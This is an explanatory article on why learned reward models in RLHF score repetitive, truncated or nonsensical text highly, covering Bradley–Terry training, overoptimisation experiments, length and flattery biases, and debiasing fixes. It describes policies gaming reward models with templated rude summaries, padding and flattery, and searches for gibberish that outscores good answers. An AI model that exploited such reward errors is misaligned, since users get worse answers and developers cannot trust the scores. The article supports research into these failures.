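# Why learned reward models assign high scores to degenerate or nonsensical text

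## How a reward model turns text into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, or sometimes a verdict in words, as a substitute for a human reader's opinion. Language model developers need this substitute because people are slow and expensive, and a single training run can use a million judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, a developer collects a limited number of human judgements and fits a reward model to them. The developer then trains a language model, called the "policy", to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

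Reward model scores match human opinion fairly well on ordinary answers. But some reward models also give high scores to text that any reader would reject, such as one phrase repeated down the page, a lone colon, or a jumble of word fragments from several alphabets. Since 2020, researchers have found such text scoring above careful answers in tasks as different as summarising forum posts and checking mathematics. This happens partly because training determines only some aspects of how a reward model scores text.

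### What the comparisons fix

Most reward models learn from preference data, pairs of responses to one prompt with a label for the better response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 such comparisons at OpenAI for a system that summarises Reddit posts. They drew the summaries from the current policy, its starting version, the posters' own summaries and a few baselines, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. Such a label doesn't show whether the winner is excellent or merely less bad than the loser. Labels are also noisy, and even the project's own researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

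To get from labels to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r for the reward model's score. The probability that a labeller picks the better response is

P = σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

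loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

Suppose the reward model gives the better response 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would change the network's weights to raise the better response's score relative to the worse one's. Trained reward models still disagree with labellers on some pairs. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the OpenAI summarisation system in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Their reward models matched the labellers' choice on 63% to 69% of held-out pairs, depending on model size, compared with 50% for guessing.

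The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability, 0.82, and the same loss, 0.20. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that adding any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every score does not change the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the same proposition and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A score of zero therefore has no meaning unless someone chooses a reference point. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

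Without a shared convention, reward models can score text on very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Over the tokens that all ten models share, the average score was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another. A score of +17 is therefore uninformative unless it is compared with the same model's score for a good answer to the same prompt.

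The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but that is easy to fix. A bigger problem is text that nobody compared with anything. Suppose labellers compared response A with response B and never looked at response C. The reward model could score C at −40 or +40 and the loss on the A–B pair would still be 0.20, because C's score appears in no term of the loss.

Most of what a language model could write is in C's position. Sun and Shen (2024) stress in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that few responses enter any comparison, and that comparisons among those few are sparse. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute reward models' failures on unfamiliar responses to annotated examples that do not cover the range of things a model might produce. Nonsense is especially rare in the training data because preference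 pairs come mostly from models that already write passable text. A page of random characters hardly ever appears, even as the losing response. Text unlike anything in a reward model's training data is called "off-distribution".

The same weights that fit A and B also compute C's score, and they retain much from the language model the developer started with. Pretraining therefore shapes C's score where the comparisons don't, so the score isn't random. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, using the same preference data and settings. The Gemma-based reward models still leaned towards words of affection, and the Llama-based ones towards words of achievement and independence. In an earlier pair of reward models, based on Gemma and Llama respectively, the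 top answers to the "greatest thing ever" prompt were "Love" and "Freedom".

Eisenstein and colleagues showed how much room that leaves for reward models to disagree. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models' accuracies on held-out summary pairs varied by less than a percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked a different favourite out of 16 candidate summaries more than half the time. Near-ties might explain some of this disagreement, but they would less easily explain why the models' rankings agreed less and less as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point. The group also fixed the floating constant by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This makes scores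 from different models comparable on the training prompts, but it does not constrain C.

### Where the number comes from

A scalar reward model, the most common type, outputs one number per response. The developer takes a pretrained language model, which turns each token into a long vector of numbers to predict the next token, and adds a "linear head" with one weight for each entry of the vector. The head multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results to produce a score. The network processes the prompt and the response together, but only the score at the last token is used. This is normally the end-of-sequence token, a special marker that closes a response. The vector at that position must therefore contain any information about the response's quality that affects the score.

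Huang and colleagues printed the head's output at successive tokens. For one summary from their smallest policy, it was −4.87 at the first token, around −7 a few tokens later, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. Only the 0.65 is a score, because training applied the loss only at the end marker. The values at earlier tokens are by-products and are nearly always negative.

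A response cut off at the length limit has no end marker. The head still returns a number at the last token, but Huang and colleagues call the reward in that case "undefined" because the head was never trained to produce a score there. They therefore assign −1 to any response without an end marker, whatever the network outputs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the same rule with a score of −10.

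An LLM judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that instead gives its verdict in words, either because a developer fine-tuned it for the job or because a prompt tells it to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a well-known prompt of this sort, which contains a user's question and two answers. Its instructions are to compare the answers briefly, ignore their length and order, and finish with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. Other judges receive a single response and a reference answer and reply yes or no to whether the two agree, which the training program converts to 1 for yes and 0 for no.

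A judge that only follows a prompt has no linear head or unanchored scale, but it has other weaknesses. Its verdict is a word the language model predicts from the whole prompt. That prompt includes the response being judged, so the response's wording can sway the verdict for reasons unrelated to its merit. The model also always produces a verdict, even when the response contains nothing to judge.

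### Selecting and training on the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged and limits how far the output distribution can move from the policy's own. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

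Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. The policy π then maximises the average, over prompts x and its own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price of moving away from it. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the output close to the sort of text that the reward model met in training.

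Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates as well as responses that are well written. Each score can be treated as the true quality of the response plus an error, and selection acts on the sum without separating the two. The harder one selects, the better and the more overrated the winner is likely to be. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the relation between policy and reward model as "semi-adversarial". When selection is so strong that true quality falls while the score still rises, it is called overoptimisation, and experimenters have measured how this develops in some detail.

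Suppose a policy falls into a meaningless loop once in 1,000 responses, and the reward model scores that loop above everything else. With one response per prompt, users see the loop on 0.1% of prompts. If the reward model picks the best of 16 responses, they see it on 1.6% of prompts, and with the best of 1,000, on 63%.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a mistake far more than that. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Christian and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper. In the notation used here it reads

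π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05. At the optimum for that setting, if a response scores one point above a rival, its probability relative to the rival's rises by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Real training stops well short of this optimum and can only reinforce responses that the policy actually writes during training. Even so, one undeserved point gives a response a large advantage. Sun and Shen argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, which is exactly true for best-of-n, but under a KL penalty the optimum also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

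The penalty is larger for some kinds of bad text than for others. If the starting model gives each token of a 50-token string of gibberish a probability of 1 in 20,000, a policy that always wrote that string would incur a penalty of about 25 points at β = 0.05. In Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, the highest- and lowest-scoring validation summaries were only about 15 points apart, so gibberish would need an extraordinary score to outweigh the penalty. The penalty for an empty but fluent sentence is far smaller, because the starting model might well have written it. The penalty's effect in real training runs is less clear-cut.

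### Kinds of degenerate text

"Degenerate" here means that a text fails as an answer on its face, with no need for expert knowledge or fact-checking. It comes in four main kinds:

- Repetitive text, which loops on a word, a phrase or a whole paragraph.
- Truncated or near-empty text, which breaks off in mid-sentence or never starts: an opening formula with no answer after it, or a bare punctuation mark.
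- Fluent nonsense, whose sentences are grammatical and carry no meaning, or none that bears on the prompt.
- Gibberish, which isn't language at all: fragments of words, computer code and different scripts in a row.

Lambert lists several of these among the signs that a training run has gone wrong, along with sudden switches of language and too many special characters. They differ widely in how closely they resemble the preference data. Gibberish is very unlike it, but a truncated answer may match the first half of a good one word for word, and fluent nonsense can share most of its vocabulary and rhythm with responses that labellers chose. The lack of similar text in the reward model's training data is therefore a natural explanation for high scores on gibberish, but a weaker one for the rest.

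### Handed over, or found by training

Reports of reward models favoring bad text often conflate two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the reward model gives such text a high score when it receives it as input. The second is that a policy would learn to produce such text during training.

Off-distribution text doesn't automatically score high. In the single-token search by Christian and colleagues, most tokens scored low with every model, and code fragments such as ".assertFalse" scored lowest on one Llama-based model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave a leading reward model sequences of 2,048 random tokens. These averaged −3.42, compared with +17.48 for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, and none scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The training loss didn't determine how random text would score, but these models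 scored it low.

A deliberate search can still find nonsensical text that reward models score highly. Christian and colleagues used the reward model's own gradients to swap tokens one at a time in answers to a question about the best thing ever. They found a string beginning "Ultimate answer & undervalued" that scored +9.68, while the worst string they found for the same question scored −16.97. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to produce gibberish that outscores GPT-5. Unlike an ordinary policy, their model had no KL penalty, and a scrambled vocabulary turned its normal sentences into gibberish before the reward model scored them. Their result shows that high-scoring gibberish exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

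Training can sometimes produce degenerate text without an attacker. Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest policies, trained normally with a KL penalty, drifted unusually far from their starting model and began to write summaries without spaces, such as one that opens "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs scored higher than the others on the training objective, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. However, GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

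## Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test of how far developers can train a policy towards a high score before its writing gets worse. They used Reddit posts with a "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read"), the poster's own summary. They kept 123,169 of about 3 million posts, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these were about relationships, and many ended with a request for advice.

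For this test the group used an earlier reward model than the project's final one, with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They trained several policies on its scores, each with a different KL penalty. The weaker the penalty, the further a policy moved from its starting model. Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, and one policy reached 250. Labellers then compared summaries from policies optimised to different degrees with the posters' own summaries.

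A gap between two scores corresponds to a probability of winning, so the reward model's scores also predicted how often each policy would win these comparisons. The summaries improved under light optimisation. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than predicted, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that labellers tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

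OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page about the project, reports that summary quality peaked when the predicted reward was about equal to the 99th percentile for the posters' own summaries. A policy could evidently move quite far, as measured by KL divergence, without harm. The project's two final policies, trained on later reward models, had KL divergences of 18 and 14, and labellers preferred their summaries to the posters' 61% and 70% of the time.

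A divergence of 250 is far outside the range of the reward model's training data. Only about 2,600 of its 47,000 training comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy's divergence from its own starting model was 1.8.

Even good policies produced summaries that were harder to score. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 67.5% of summary pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but on 57.4% of pairs from the reinforcement-learning policy of the same size. Labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71% to 60%, so much of the drop probably came from the summaries in each pair being closer in quality.

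In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the people who judged the final policies had also supplied the training labels. If so, their judgments should have favoured the policies, which were tuned to their tastes. That would make the decline more striking, because the labellers would be rejecting text that a model of their own preferences had scored highly.

### "pls halp"

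The paper's appendix prints eight summaries from the policy at 250. One, for a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees". In an ordinary policy's summary of the same post, he would like to start and asks whether it is too late. All eight samples contain a run of three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and the abbreviation "pls", and five of them end in "pls halp". The wording between these fixed parts changes with the post. For example, the summary of a post about a broken fridge mentions a landlord who keeps putting off the repair. Stiennon and colleagues judged that the samples "still reflect the rough gist of the post".

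The policy had found one template and filled it in for every post. The summaries aren't gibberish, and no single one loops, so the repetition appears only when they are compared. A reward model that scores each summary separately can't detect that the last thousand ended with the same plea. The starting model would rarely have written anything like them. Over a summary of roughly 50 tokens, a divergence of 250 means that the policy made each token it wrote, on average, about 150 times as likely as the starting model did.

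Nostalgebraist found it funny that a reward model that otherwise matched people's preferences well scored one rude closing phrase so highly. Other tests in the paper suggest where part of the phrase came from. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. The dataset was full of people asking for help with their relationships, so a faithful summary would often have ended with a question, and "pls halp" looks like an exaggerated form of one. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't test that phrase by itself, and it wouldn't explain the swearing.

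The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, made the mistake with the added question only about 26% of the time, but it did worse on repetition. It scored a post's title written twice in a row higher than the same title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Yet the larger model did well on a subtler error of meaning, picking the correct version about 97% of the time when the group swapped the roles of the people in a summary.

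### A gold reward model in place of people

Tracing the rise and fall in detail takes far more human judgements than a developer can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. They called it the "gold" reward model and defined true quality as the score it gave.

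A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to instructions, and the group labelled the response with the higher gold-model score in each pair as the better one. They made 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth for checking. On the rest, they trained smaller reward models, called "proxies", of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised the policy for a proxy's score and used the gold score to measure how quality changed. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold score to a standard deviation of 1.

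The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let R be the average gold score and d the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that the group fitted for each method and each proxy. The first governs how fast quality climbs and the second how soon and how steeply it turns down. (This β has nothing to do with the β that sets the KL penalty.)

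If α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n, values chosen here only for easy arithmetic, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where the gold score is α²/4β = 0.6. A d of 2 is a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n sampling reaches at about n = 147. Picking the best of 10,000 responses takes nearly 70 times the computation, raises d to about 2.87, and lowers the gold score to 0.49.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold score there is 0.90. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it still predicted the gold score well.

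KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning covered a much larger KL divergence, both while the gold score was rising and while it was falling. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

One of the questions behind the paper's best-of-n averages was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about the swirling winds of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and that sentence still had the highest proxy score among 1,000 responses. The sentence is fluent but has nothing to do with the riddle. None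 of the winning answers printed for this riddle is garbled like the Reddit samples, so a falling gold curve is evidence that answers get worse on average, but it doesn't measure how often a policy writes nonsense.

### Why noise is not enough

A reward model's error might seem to explain the fall by itself, since selection favours responses that the model overrates. Gao and colleagues show that simple noise predicts something milder. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true quality is then

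s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls.

Since it did turn down in the experiments, either the errors had a different distribution or they depended on the kind of text being scored. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the second possibility. In their account, features that used to correlate with quality, such as answer length, may stop doing so as optimisation moves the policy away from the proxy's training data. They class this as "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The Reddit template fits that account better than random error, because all eight samples share the same peculiarities.

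### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies led to less overoptimisation. With the policy and the data held fixed, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, and the gold score reached a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size, so the benefit of a larger proxy was almost entirely a later and gentler decline.

More training data also improved gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A proxy that gives both responses the same score has a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686. Repeating the same data helped very little. Four passes over those 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons brought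 it to 0.655.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The gold scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The group ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty because the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early.

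### What a synthetic judge can and cannot measure

The gold model made thousands of measurements practical, and it applied one fixed standard throughout. When human labellers start rating a policy lower, some of the change may come from tired or inconsistent labellers. With the gold model, any gap between its scores and the proxy's arises because the proxy failed to learn the gold model's standard.

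The method cannot detect how far the gold model departs from what people want. On the riddle, the response that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as an improvement, though someone who knows the riddle would be unlikely to agree.

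Gao and colleagues also worry that reward models resemble one another. Their gold model and proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If both score the same bad text too highly, the gold score will not fall when the policy starts to write it. This is a serious limitation for degenerate text, and it suggests the measured curves are more likely to understate the harm than exaggerate it. The rise and fall can't be an artefact of the synthetic judge, though, because Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human labellers. The exact formulas have weaker support, because Gao and colleagues fitted them only to gold scores.

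### Later tests, to 2026

*Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book describes this as a recurring pattern in training runs, in which the reward climbs while evaluation scores peak and then decline. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's summarisation gains with open models, and the gains grew with model size.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the measurements to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results therefore show that quality also rises and then falls with these methods, but they add little support for the logarithm in the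 formula.

The missing formula for data came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They also proved a ceiling on the gain in gold score for a simplified model of the problem:

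gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula σ is the standard deviation of gold scores across responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the bound rises with √K, which matches the early climb Gao and colleagues measured. Once K passes the logarithm, the bound levels off, and only more comparisons can raise it, not further optimisation. The bound doesn't predict the fall that follows.

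In the experiments, the peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, so each further improvement of the same size takes a larger multiple of the data than the last. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of the labels. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

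## Length and formatting that pass for quality

Answer length is the best-studied example of a feature that raises reward model scores but merely accompanies good answers. Gao and colleagues suspected that optimisation breaks the link between length and quality. In many preference datasets the longer response wins somewhat more often, plausibly because it contains more of what the reader wanted. A reward model can fit such labels by scoring the content, the word count or both.

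### A word count that fits every pair

Suppose the winning and losing responses in three training pairs have 90 and 50 words, 150 and 100 words, and 220 and 160 words. The winners are also more accurate, which is why the labellers chose them. A reward model that ignores meaning and gives 0.1 points per word would produce score gaps of 4, 5 and 6. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give each of the labellers' choices a probability of at least 98%, with an average loss of about 0.009. A reward model that scored accuracy could reduce the loss by at most that amount, so training on these pairs would barely favour it.

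The two reward models score answers differently when the longer answer isn't the more accurate one. The model that counts words gives a correct 40-word answer 4 points. It gives 50 points to a ten-word sentence repeated 50 times, and the formula predicts that a labeller would almost certainly choose the repeated sentence over the correct answer.

If the winner in one of the four pairs were 50 words shorter than the loser, the loss on that pair would be 5.0, and the average loss over all four pairs would rise to 1.26. That is worse than the 0.69 a reward model gets by scoring every response the same.

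### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length earned a great deal of reward, even though the shorter response wins in many pairs in real preference data. They trained reward models and policies, all based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogue responses that a language model wrote when prompted for better or worse behaviour.

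| Singhal and colleagues' results | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
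| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, a reward model given only which response was longer could reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.687 at best. Yet the trained reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs of responses through training. Most pairs kept score gaps near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. When the gap was wide, the longer response usually had the higher score, whether or not the label favored it. Length was apparently the easiest pattern to learn in data that was otherwise hard to fit. The reward models also learned other patterns, since they matched 61.5%, 70% and 80% of held-out labels on the three datasets, several points more than always picking the longer response would.

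To measure how much of the reward gain came from something other than length, the group sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is based on little data, because few responses from the trained policy were as short as those from the starting model. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so most of the gain still came from longer responses.

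The group then removed the reward model altogether and trained policies on

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which peaks at a target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT). These policies did about as well as the ones trained on learned rewards. The judges here were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favour long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the group simply took the longest of eight responses from the starting WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The length-trained policy won 56% with 118 tokens.

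Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty partly explains the win rate of the policy rewarded only for length. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so it may write more by adding detail rather than by repeating itself, which would probably take it further from that model. Without the penalty, the policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

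### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Other surface features are nearly as easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures two format biases by counting exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", and the asterisks that mark bold text. Simply correlating these counts with scores can mislead, because longer answers tend to have more lists and bold text.

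Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness separately. They had GPT-4o add one of these features to a response and then rewrite the result without it, so that GPT-4o had rewritten both versions. In one example, adding jargon turned a sentence about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They used 100 questions for each feature and asked three people to judge every pair.

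Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. LLM judges had trouble especially with flattery, choosing the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

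Some of these preferences were only weakly present in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances, much as the WebGPT reward model did with length.

Adding preference data can also reduce how much a model rewards an unintended feature. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained before and one after Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness was added. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features, two intended and 17 unintended, and the researchers then estimated how many points each feature was worth with the others held constant. On a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2, harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, while eloquence, an unintended feature,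 fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

In 26% of the pairs, the reward model still gave the higher score after this training to the response that the human labeller had rejected. Not all of those are the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, and Revel and colleagues found many pairs nearly impossible to tell apart. Tone had a small but real effect. When the researchers had another model rewrite 1% of the data in a different tone, agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%, and a more positive tone in the rejected response raised the odds of a new error by about 12%.

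A much larger effect turned up in mathematics. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the prompts and responses in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as adding quotation marks, typos or empty phrases like "and true is true", or paraphrasing whole answers. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct answer had its result in a typeset box and every wrong one had it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

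This benchmark result shows the same problem as the toy example, except that the reward model relied partly on a box instead of the word count. Its accuracy was still 73%, well above chance, so it had also learned something about the mathematics. Other changes pushed some reward models below 50%. Of the seven scalar models, the one that scored best on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

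### People like lists too

People often want longer, well-organised answers, so a reward model that favours them may be doing its job. The evidence partly supports this. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample of training data, when only one response was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. Their reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of rewritten pairs, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually preferred the lists too.

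The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but made different choices on roughly 40% of individual pairs. Matching averages are therefore less reassuring for flattery, since a reward model can reward it at the right overall rate but in the wrong cases.

A reward model's scores also depend on who labeled its training data. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, cite earlier work in which crowd workers often judged answers by surface properties, while experts paid more attention to whether they were factual and complete. A reward model trained on the crowd workers' labels could match their preferences perfectly and still give high scores to answers that an expert would rate poorly.

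People who prefer fuller answers presumably value what the extra words contain, so their preference is a weak reason to reward padding. A score tied to word count rises just as much when the extra words add nothing. A reward model can avoid this without ignoring length entirely. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets a more sensible standard, that length alone should never lift a wrong answer above a right one.

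### Repairs and their side effects

The most direct fix is a length penalty, which subtracts from the reward for each extra token. Singhal and colleagues tried one, but on WebGPT and Stack the policy then failed to improve its reward. On RLCD the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they beat answers from ordinary training in only 44% of comparisons.

Changing the data worked better in some cases. The group discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. On WebGPT, it also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Another approach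 added pairs that ranked a losing answer to the right question above a winning answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two linear heads, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the preference labels. An extra term in the loss,

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length),

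pushes everything related to length into the second head, which the developer then discards before training the policy. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At a given answer length, the resulting policies also did better in LLM-judged comparisons than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterexample pairs by taking training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and having GPT-4o add it to the losing response. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the new pairs taught the models to mark down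 features they hadn't overvalued.

Wu and colleagues instead penalised the reward model for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. On RewardBench's harder conversations, the penalty reduced the average accuracy lost under their changes to the test from 16.6 points to 8.7. It also helped with changes unrelated to paraphrasing. However, accuracy on the unaltered test fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

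Developers can also edit a finished reward model. Suppose p is a direction, of length 1, in which the network's final vector h moves as answers get longer. Fein and colleagues estimate p by subtracting the average vector for concise answers from the average for wordy ones, and then remove that direction from h:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

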